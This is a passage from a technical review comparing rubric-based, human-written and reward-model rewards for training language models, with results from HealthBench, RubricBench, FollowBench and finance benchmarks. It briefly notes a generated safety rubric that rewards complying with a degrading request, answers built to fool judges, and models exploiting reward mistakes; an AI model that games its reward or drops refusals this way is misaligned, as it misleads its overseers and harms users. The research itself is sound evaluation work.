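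*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the cleanest comparison, because it uses the same criteria, training judge and four-billion-parameter target model for both methods and averages three runs. On the physicians' criteria, the model trained with the single rating scored almost 11 points higher than the one trained with the other method, but still below the untrained model's 54.1. In science, where the criteria require whole derivations, the single rating recovered at most 3.2 points. The researchers suspect that a long list of such criteria overburdens the judge.

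A single rating is also coarser than a sum. Gunjal and colleagues trained on groups of 16 answers, and a judge with only ten possible ratings would have to give some of those answers the same rating. The bicarbonate rubric allows 34 different sums. Gunjal and colleagues' models still did better with the single rating, which suggests that many of the finer distinctions in a sum are not worth learning.

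### What tiers and specific criteria contribute

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric one at a time and trained on HealthBench prompts with each resulting rubric. The last column shows the different figures that an earlier version of the paper gives for the same comparison.

| Rubric used in training | Score | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Essential items only | 34.9% | 35.6% |
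| All items, no tier labels | 38.8% | 37.6% |
| All items except pitfalls | 37.2% | 38.4% |
| Full rubric | 37.2% | 37.2% |

Using only the Essential items lowered the score by about two points in both versions. Removing the tier labels did no harm in either, and may have helped. In these runs the judge took the labels into account as words and gave a single rating, so the results don't test the values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 in a sum. In a closer test of those weights, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized recommending a needless test. The criteria were still summed, and the score on the physicians' criteria was 25.3, compared with 26.0 before the changes. So far, the choice of criteria and the way they are combined seem to matter more than their exact weights.

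Writing criteria for each prompt makes a bigger difference, at least in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a generic list of four criteria for every prompt: the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. In the earlier version, training with the generic list on HealthBench prompts led to a score of 29.0%, 8 points below the full prompt-specific rubric. When the researchers trained on their own medical questions and summed the verdicts, the generic list scored 24.7%, slightly below the 24.9% from a judge that rated answers with no rubric. Prompt-specific lists scored 25.6% when o3-mini wrote them and 29.8% when GPT-4o did.

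The science results are less clear. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the model trained with the generic list scored 34.9%, and those trained with the summed prompt-specific lists scored 33.3% and 30.3%. Repeated runs of the test varied by two to five points, so these differences may be noise. Either way, they don't show that prompt-specific criteria helped on this test.

### The judge's work

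A judge can check one criterion per request or the whole list at once. Separate requests keep one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge has to process the prompt and answer again for each criterion. Each medical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lasted 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 153,600 answers in total. With 20 to 30 criteria per answer, separate requests would have required about 3.1 to 4.6 million calls. The judge instead received the whole list and returned true or false for each item, without explanations. The final HealthBench scoring, which covered far fewer answers, used one request per criterion.

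The judge can also give partial credit. Yu and colleagues allow 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that need interpretation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a problem with finer scales. Even a judge that correctly separates good answers from bad may separate them by different amounts on different criteria. If good and bad answers get 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion has four times the influence even when both have equal weight. Converting every score to yes or no removes the imbalance but produces many ties. Yu and colleagues instead stretch the scores within each group. In text-reading tasks, for example, an answer with one wrong character and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9. After stretching, the better one gets 1 and the worse one 0.5, which keeps both at or above the pass mark.

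In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues have a judge score answers from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. The judge's score varies between attempts, so they average 25 scores per item. They then average the items, weighted by importance, and train only on the 40% of answer pairs that differ most on at least one item. Scoring took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 40 hours for five scores per item and 32 hours for three. Five is probably enough for most purposes, since using three or five scores worked about as well as 25 on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, especially for constraints on an answer's content or situation.

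Averaging a judge's scores cannot correct a mistake that it makes every time, and language models are unreliable at counting. For requirements such as "contains the letter R at least three times", Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a small program, but only if the model was highly confident that code could check the requirement exactly. They averaged the program's score, either 0 or 100, with the judge's. The programs can also be wrong. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a garbled mixture of languages. The judge gave the same response 0, so it still received half the credit for that item.

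The researchers trained models with each kind of scoring and tested them on FollowBench. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint.

| Scoring used in training | Overall | Format constraints | Content constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

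The combination is best overall because it does better on content, even though programs can rarely check content. On format, where programs should help most, the model trained without them did best. Leaving the programs out also gave a better result, 55.3% against 51.7%, when the researchers started from a model with no instruction training. The programs' accuracy as checks is therefore a stronger reason to use them than these training results.

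Yu and colleagues use programs more strictly. For a checkable criterion, the judge model only copies the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a position in the image, and a fixed program compares it with the correct value. The model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy that by mistake. The researchers also forbid criteria that reduce a complex judgment to a yes/no value for the program to confirm, because the model would then be making the judgment. About 61% of the criteria in their judge's training data were checkable in this way. With the program, the judge wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of answers designed to fool it, compared with 21.2% without it. The answer to an image question is often a number or a location. Medical advice contains fewer such values, though the bicarbonate dose is one.

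A larger judge costs more per answer, so it matters how much the judge's size affects the trained model. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with judges of several sizes, with and without rubrics. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without. The biggest gain, 0.047, came with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had produced the weakest model without a rubric. The range of scores was only slightly narrower with rubrics (0.029) than without (0.034), although Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubric scores as more tightly clustered. The worst result with a rubric was almost level with the best result without one. For a developer with a small judge, adding a rubric may therefore help about as much as paying for a larger model.

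## How closely generated criteria match human judgement

Researchers compare generated rubrics with human judgement in three ways. To measure overlap, they count how many of an expert's criteria also appear in the generated rubric. To measure score agreement, they score the same answers with the expert's rubric and the generated one, then compare the results. To measure preference accuracy, they show people pairs of answers and check how often the generated rubric gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, which doesn't require a human-written rubric.

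The same rubric can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a doctor's rubric for the feverish two-year-old requires the right dose for the child's weight, while the generated rubric only requires a dose. Both rubrics cover dosage, but they score an answer with the wrong dose differently. Two rubrics with no criteria in common can still rank answers identically if the careful answers happen to be better in every respect. For training, it matters most that a rubric correctly orders a group of answers to the same prompt, because GRPO only compares answers within that group.

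### Human and generated criteria on the same pairs

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers selected from existing preference datasets, with a human-written rubric for each prompt. Two experts drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria the experts agreed on. The experts did not see the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

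A model then chose the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table shows the preference accuracy of DeepSeek-v3.2. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of prompt | Share of pairs | No rubric | Model's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
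| General chat | 36.5% | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Science and maths | 23.8% | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Coding | 23.9% | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Safety | 7.0% | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |
| All | 100% | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

DeepSeek's own rubrics raised its accuracy by 19 points, and human rubrics raised it by 27 points more than that. The gap between generated and human rubrics was similar for the six other models tested, at 22 to 28 points. The same model judged the answers with both sets of rubrics, so the difference comes from the criteria.

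The gap is smallest for instruction following, where the prompt states most of the requirements. It is largest for safety, although that result covers only about 80 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern, with a gap of 11 points in instruction following and 66 points in safety. In science and maths, DeepSeek did no better with its own rubrics than with none.

One of the safety prompts asks for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a short, respectful refusal. The generated rubric requires dialogue and sensory detail, so it favours the answer that complies. If this rubric supplied the reward, training would make refusals less likely. Not all automatic judges have this problem. Without any rubric, three models trained specifically for evaluation scored between 59% and 64% on the safety pairs, about twice DeepSeek's accuracy with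 its own rubric.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Besides the need to refuse, a prompt may leave other requirements unstated. Another of Zhang and colleagues' prompts is a request for Java code that converts SQL database queries into the format used by MongoDB, a different kind of database, and that can "handle all the cases". The experts considered this unrealistic. Their rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and provide working code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle all the cases and adds demands that the user never made, such as the use of a particular code library. An answer that admits its limits and covers a subset of queries therefore scores higher than one that falsely claims to be complete under the human rubric, but lower under the generated one.

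This example is less clear-cut than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues also include the same request in a list of judging errors. They treat it as a mistake to prefer an answer that compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. If this is the answer with openly stated limits, it fails the human rubric's requirement for working code.

In another case, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the omission and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human rubric is debatable, since some users would be happy with a calculation that states its assumption.

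Zhang and colleagues measured overlap for five methods to find out how often generated rubrics miss what experts consider important. The methods were RocketEval, TICK, Auto-Rubric, CheckEval and a version of Liu and colleagues' OpenRubrics that prompts a general-purpose model instead of using its trained rubric writer.

| Method | Criteria per prompt | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria matching no human one |
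|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics, prompt only | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Even lists of about 15 criteria missed around half of the human ones. CheckEval, the method that starts from broad criteria chosen by people, recovered the most.

The last column is weaker evidence because the unmatched criteria, which Zhang and colleagues call hallucinations, are not necessarily wrong. Their rule treats two criteria as equivalent only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Longer lists can also leave more criteria unmatched. If a human rubric has five criteria and a generated one has 15, and each human criterion has exactly one counterpart, ten of the generated criteria (67%) will have no match even though the list is complete. RocketEval's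 figure is stronger evidence because its lists are about as short as the human ones, yet more than half of their criteria have no match. The matching is also approximate, since the model that did it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

In a separate check, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the prompt. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. So most unmatched criteria are probably at least somewhat relevant to the prompt. The generated criteria were also more often extremely rigid (12.8% against 7.7%), for example by requiring exact wording.

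A rubric of reasonable criteria can still lead to the wrong choice if it lacks the one or two that determine which answer is better. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

### How far the gap applies to ordinary prompts

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, keeping only those that met at least one of three conditions: the prompt combined several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone; or a correct conclusion was reached through faulty reasoning. This selection explains how DeepSeek scored below guessing when it judged without a rubric. Accuracy should be higher on ordinary pairs, where the worse answer is less often the longer or more polished one. Liu and colleagues'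 trained writer and judge, for example, averaged 70.1% on less selective tests.

The selection may also have widened the gap between human and generated rubrics. To find pairs with faulty reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had several judge models reason about the answers, and kept pairs that showed at least two kinds of error. They don't make clear whether the errors were in the answers or in the judges' reasoning. If they were in the judges' reasoning, the filter selected for prompts that models misunderstand, but not for ones that human experts misunderstand. The 27-point gap is therefore a fair estimate for difficult pairs, but probably too high for ordinary ones.

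On these difficult pairs, though, there is good evidence that the criteria are the main problem. Two human annotators judged 100 of the pairs using both kinds of rubric.

| Who judged the answers | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Replacing the human rubric with a generated one lowered the annotators' score by 31 points and Gemini's by 29, so better judging does not make up for poor criteria. Replacing the annotators with Gemini lowered the score by only 7 to 9 points, partly because judges sometimes ignore a requirement they have just applied. In a coding example, the rubric required a complete replacement function. The judge found that one answer lacked it but still chose that answer for its better explanation.

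No annotator judged the pairs without a rubric, so the test doesn't show whether people would do better without a generated one. The models in the main experiment generally did better with a generated rubric than with no rubric.

### What extra information adds

The models in that experiment wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics agree better with physicians when the model writing them also sees a reference answer. They built 3,027 pairs of answers from HealthBench. Each pair contained an answer that physicians had approved and a worse version that OpenAI's o3 had made from it, for instance by removing a safety warning, making the advice vaguer or adding a subtle error. People then checked that the altered answer was objectively worse.

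Judge models of several sizes rated the answers from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Rubrics improved preference accuracy at every size, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

This is a much easier test than Zhang and colleagues' because o3 made the worse answers by damaging good ones. Many of the changes remove something, and a checklist is good at catching omissions. The benefit of reference answers may also be inflated. The rubric writer's reference was probably the physician-approved answer, which is the better one in each pair, so the writer could list the same details that o3 removed. In training, the target model's answers are not edited copies of the reference, so a rubric that closely follows the reference may be less useful.

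Models struggle to supply clinical detail without this kind of help. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write rubrics for HealthBench prompts and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. In one prompt, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if complications arise. The physicians wrote 14 criteria, which include raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first and massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. They also penalise suggesting manoeuvres that she could not perform on herself. The model's ten criteria cover urgent transfer, warning signs and contacting emergency services, but none of these specific instructions.

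The model's rubric has another fault, which Dhole does not discuss. All five criteria with negative weights describe good behaviour. One gives −4 to an answer that "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative weights to −17, so an answer that met every criterion would score zero. The fault is probably common, since physician-written answers to 300 prompts averaged −0.035 on the model's rubrics and 0.366 on the physicians' own.

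Dhole and Agichtein find 20 similar prompts and show the model the physicians' rubrics for them. The table shows the rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and those from the physicians'.

| What the rubric writer saw | Correlation with physician-rubric scores |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.426 |
| Prompt and physician rubrics for random prompts | 0.466 |
| Prompt and physician rubrics for similar prompts | 0.495 |
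| Same, with the writer's reasoning step turned off | 0.545 |

Adding random examples helped about as much as then switching to similar ones. Random examples also raised the average score to 0.397, close to the physicians' 0.366, so they may help partly by showing the model how to use negative weights. Similar examples also improved the content of the rubrics, reducing the share of physician criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, although the rubrics became more repetitive.

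These correlations use one answer per prompt across many prompts. They measure whether both rubrics give high scores on the same prompts, not whether they agree about which of several answers to a prompt is best.

### Matching the topic and matching the value

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides a test in financial research that is closer to what GRPO needs. Eight models answered each question, and the researchers checked whether generated and expert rubrics ranked the eight answers in the same order.

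Their system does far more work per rubric than those described so far. Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as which evidence to accept and how to divide the points. For each question, an agent then researches the expected figures using web search and code. A second agent, from a different model family, reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Neither agent sees a reference answer or the answers the rubric will score.

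The table compares the system with three simpler methods on BigFinanceBench, a set of 50 questions. Qworld expands each question into scenarios and perspectives before writing criteria, and EvalAgent collects criteria from web pages. All four use the same model to write the rubrics.

| Method | Expert criteria covered by topic | Expert criteria covered with the same value | Rank correlation with expert scores | Average difference in score |
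|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qworld | 91.8% | 24.1% | 0.423 | 26.1 points |
| EvalAgent | 89.9% | 24.2% | 0.491 | 26.4 points |
| One request to the model | 65.1% | 32.5% | 0.488 | 26.3 points |
| Lee and colleagues | 77.7% | 60.8% | 0.616 | 19.0 points |

Qworld covers almost every topic in the expert rubrics but ranks the answers worst. One of its criteria may be that an answer gives a company's debt ratio, without stating what the ratio should be. A correct answer and a plausible wrong one then get the same credit, as with the dose for the feverish child. Lee and colleagues' rubrics cover fewer topics but include far more of the values. If there are no ties, their correlation of 0.616 means that they put about 81% of answer pairs in the same order as the expert rubrics, compared with 71% for Qworld.

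When Lee and colleagues used the first agent's draft without review of its research, the rubrics covered only 41.9% of the expert criteria with the same value, and the correlation fell to 0.523.

The system's advantage is less certain on the other two sets of questions, where its lead over the best simple method was within the margin of error. On one of them, FrontierFinance, EvalAgent ranked the answers slightly better than the system did. The researchers also compared the rubrics with human grades on ten finance tasks from another benchmark. The system's rubrics ordered 22 of 26 answer pairs as the graders had, while rubrics from a single request did so for 16 of 27. With so few pairs, the full system's true rate of agreement with the graders could be from about 70% to 96%.

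Research for each question can also take the writing agent up to an hour and the reviewing agents up to 50 minutes. For a training set of 20,000 prompts, that could add up to nearly 37,000 hours of agent time. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on their rubrics.

### Where experts disagree

A rubric cannot agree with every expert if the experts disagree with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automatic score agrees with experts, and how well experts agree with each other, on long, cited reports that answer computer science questions. The score is the average of four parts. One uses a generated rubric of points that a report should cover, and the other three check whether the report is relevant and whether its citations support its claims.

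Two experts who compared the same reports gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The automatic score agreed with the experts almost as often, on 51.6%, though this is well below the 84.9% that DeepSeek reached with human rubrics. The first two figures are low partly because experts could declare a tie, and a tie from only one of them counted as a disagreement. Agreement was also lower when the systems that wrote the reports were close in quality. The same difficulty probably arises in GRPO, where all the answers in a group come from a single model.

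Agreement also depended on what Hwang and colleagues asked the experts. In a smaller study of 20 questions, the rubric part of the score matched the experts' overall preference on only 25.0% of pairs. When the experts instead rated whether each report covered everything they expected, it matched on 58.3%. The results were almost the same (25.3% and 60.0%) for a second group of questions, which the experts had written themselves. A rubric can therefore measure coverage reasonably well and still predict preference poorly, because people also care about other things. The experts also differed in their priorities. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

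Experts seem to approve of generated rubrics more readily than their own scores agree with the scores those rubrics produce. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used a model to turn instructors' solutions to business school cases into rubrics. Three people with grading experience wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers before seeing the automatic versions. Their scores and those from the generated rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.54. The comparison covers only ten assignments, and if each is treated as one data point, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.

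The graders then reviewed the automatic rubrics and scores. They rated every rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they considered the automatic score as good as their own or better. But accepting a rubric is easier than independently writing the same one, and the graders' own scores often differed from each other.

Lee and colleagues asked three in-house analysts to compare an expert rubric with a generated one for each of 45 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric 107 times and the expert rubric 21 times, with seven ties. The analysts may share some of the system's standards, since its reusable criteria were developed from in-house analysts' questions. Still, the result suggests that a departure from an expert rubric is not always an error. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained factual mistakes, such as the claim that Intel's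 data-centre revenue fell in 2024, when it rose.

On FrontierFinance, the generated rubrics agreed least with expert scores, yet the analysts preferred them in 42 of 45 comparisons. The analysts objected that some expert rubrics gave points for facts the question had not asked for. Low agreement on those questions may therefore reflect faults in the expert rubrics.

The analysts also disagreed about how a rubric should assign points. One preferred rubrics that put most of the points on the final answer. Another wanted points for each step of a calculation, so that one early error would not lose them all. A third objected to an expert rubric because an answer that stopped halfway, and was no use to the reader, could still earn half the points. No single weighting can satisfy all three, so a developer who trains on such rubrics has to decide how many points an unfinished calculation should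 earn.

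## Training results against human-written rubrics, rules and preference labels

On RubricBench's difficult pairs, models chose the human-preferred answer far more often with human rubrics than with generated ones. That gap may not carry over to training, where a rubric is useful if it improves the model trained on it. The cleanest test is to train copies of one model on the same prompts, changing only the source of the reward, and compare the results. At least three projects have done this with generated and human-written rubrics. Generated rubrics roughly matched human ones in one project, did worse in another, and did better on the main test in the third.

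### Human-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench, both with the physicians' rubrics and with generated ones. They tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts, scoring its answers against the physicians' criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. When training used a rubric, the judge gave each answer a single rating for the whole rubric.

| Source of the reward | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
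|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The model trained on the best generated rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than the one trained on physicians' rubrics, which is too small a lead to show that the generated rubrics are better. The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs on HealthBench, and what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% as the full-rubric baseline in the test that removed parts of the rubric. A repeat of either run could therefore reverse the order. A tie is still a good result for the generated rubrics, because physicians wrote the test's criteria, which should favour the model trained on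 physicians' rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues also write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. In their table, adding only a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points, adding only a rubric raised it by 8.1, and adding both raised it by 12. So a developer who already has good reference answers gains about four points from turning them into rubrics. Reference answers were much less useful as examples to copy, since a model fine-tuned to imitate experts' answers scored only 20.4%.

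Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found an advantage for human rubrics. People wrote rubrics containing 49,082 criteria in total for 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 science and maths problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote rubrics for the same prompts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of rubric, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the results on held-out prompts. They also trained a copy on plain ratings from o3-mini.

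| Test | Starting model | Plain rating | Generated rubrics | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts, score on human criteria | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Everyday prompts, win rate | 39.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
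| Science and maths, score on human criteria | 33.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Science and maths, win rate | 31.9 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human rubrics led on seven of the nine measures. On the two sets of held-out prompts, the generated rubrics produced 59% to 73% of the improvement that the human ones did. On everyday prompts, the generated rubrics were barely better than plain ratings, but that comparison is slightly uneven because o3-mini gave the plain ratings itself, while a different model applied o3-mini's rubrics.

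Answer length may explain part of the advantage of human rubrics. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, they led by 6.9 points, but the lead disappeared once scores were adjusted for length. The win rates on the held-out prompts were not adjusted this way. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the generated rubrics' lead of 0.4 points amounts to less than one question.

The two projects' results conflict less than they seem to. Rezaei and colleagues describe datasets of prompts, rubrics and sample model answers but don't mention reference answers, so o3-mini probably wrote its rubrics from the prompts alone. The comparable figure from Gunjal and colleagues is then 32.0%, 2.8 points below the figure for the physicians' rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues' gaps on human criteria are similar, at 2.2 and 2.1 points. Training on generated rubrics seems to give scores two or three points lower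 than training on human-written ones when the rubric writer has only the prompt, and perhaps no lower when it has a trusted answer.

The case where generated rubrics won is harder to interpret. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,000 HealthBench prompts and tested it on the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench Hard. One copy learned from the physicians' rubrics, and another learned from rubrics that a second version of the same model wrote without guidance from human rubrics. The rubric-writing model was also trained, with rewards for rubrics that separated the answers' scores, covered a range of criteria and helped the target model revise its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge throughout.

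| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Physicians' rubrics | Model's own rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.8 | 27.8 | 34.0 |
| Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions | 45.7 | 42.2 | 41.7 |
| MT-Bench (chat, first turn, out of 10) | 7.50 | 6.04 | 6.55 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 38.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |

On HealthBench Hard, training with the model's own rubrics scored six points higher than training with the physicians'. On the other three tests, both copies of the model got worse. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. They averaged each answer's score across several generated rubrics but used only one physicians' rubric. Averaging reduces the effect of faults in any one rubric, so some of the advantage may come from averaging rather than from who wrote the criteria. Training the rubric writer can't fully explain the advantage, because its rubrics still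 produced better results than the physicians' when the researchers left it untrained during this stage. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from rubrics written by a copy of itself. A simpler possibility is that a small model rarely meets the physicians' criteria, so its answers to a prompt often get similar scores.

### What experts do when they write for training

Other projects show that expert rubrics work as rewards, but they do not show that generated rubrics would work less well. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that Surge AI, a supplier of human-made training data, built for 1,000 prompts, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and the share of criteria met as the reward. On the held-out prompts,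 that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not had this training.

The gains, which all come from one training run, carried over to tests created by other teams. On MultiChallenge, which covers long conversations, the score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, even though every training prompt was a single request.

The experts took steps that most rubric writers skip. Before writing any criteria, they read several model answers and restated what the user wanted and why. In one prompt, a user asks for help with their Spanish but fluently summarises an economics article written in Spanish. A rubric that took the request literally would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The experts also tested each criterion on the judge. They graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict, then edited the answer to change the correct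 verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed this test because the judge flagged "his heart", so the experts rewrote it to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. Mehta and colleagues did not train on rubrics made without these steps, so the steps' contribution is unknown. A model could also carry out most of them.

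AdvancedIF, a 2025 project from Meta, has an evaluation set of more than 1,600 prompts with rubrics written by experts. For training, however, Mehta and colleagues report that the Meta team paired human-written prompts with generated rubrics and used a judge it had fine-tuned for the purpose. This raised the score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points. Mehta and colleagues' model gained 8.4 points on the same test, from 28.2% to 36.6%, without training on any AdvancedIF prompts. They take this as a sign that models learn more per example from expert rubrics, but concede that the starting models and training methods differ. *Autorubric* reports a small training run that used AdvancedIF's expert criteria, with a judge that cost about $12, but the run had no generated rubrics for comparison.

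### Preference labels

The usual alternative to a rubric is a reward model trained on preference labels. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares the two on the same training prompts. Either a checklist score or a reward model picked the better of two answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on these choices with DPO. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers against the checklists. The reward models were Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). The last column covers a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the 72-billion-parameter model's ratings of four fixed qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

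| Test | Starting model | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM | Four fixed qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
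| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists gave the best results on the three tests of following detailed instructions, though on InFoBench they beat the reward model ArmoRM by only 0.6 points. Skywork, the other reward model, did better than checklists on both tests of general chat. On AlpacaEval it led by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after adjusting for length, and ArmoRM also slightly beat checklists. Checklists gave more consistent gains, improving the model on all five tests, while both reward models made it worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

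The damage was greatest for constraints on an answer's content, such as a request to take inflation into account when discussing interest rates. Checklist training improved the model's FollowBench score on these constraints, while training with the Skywork reward model lowered it from 60.0% to 52.8%. One reason may be that a reward model's scores depend on differences the user never asked about. For the request to write a sentence with the word "dense", Skywork gave one acceptable sentence about a forest 33.1 and another 8.0. The judge with the checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. When two answers don't really differ in quality, training on Skywork's preference between them teaches the model a preference about wording that doesn't help it follow the request.

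The reward models were nevertheless better at predicting preferences. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, they picked the right answer in 97% to 98% of reasoning pairs, compared with 88.5% for checklists. On safety, they scored 90.5% and 93.0%, compared with 71.4% for checklists. A reward that predicts preferences less accurately can therefore still train a better model, at least for following instructions. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

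This is only a partial test of human labels against generated criteria. Both reward models were ready-made, so nobody had labelled answers to these prompts. GRPO would also give the target model more chances than DPO to exploit a reward's mistakes, and Viswanathan and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

Preference labels can also improve rubrics, as in Rubric-ARM. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained by DPO on Rubric-ARM's rewards, scored 80.4 on IFEval and 83.7 on InFoBench. The same model scored 78.6 and 84.1 when trained with Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, without preference labels. The labels do not appear to have helped much on these two tests, though the projects may have used different training prompts.

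### Rules written once

People can also write one set of rules and apply it to every prompt, as OpenAI did for safety with its rule-based rewards (Mu et al., 2024). Researchers wrote short statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user, and specified which should be true for each kind of request. A model estimated whether each statement was true, and a simple formula turned the estimates into a reward. The researchers added this to the reward from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. Rules suit this task because the right way to refuse varies little between harmful requests.

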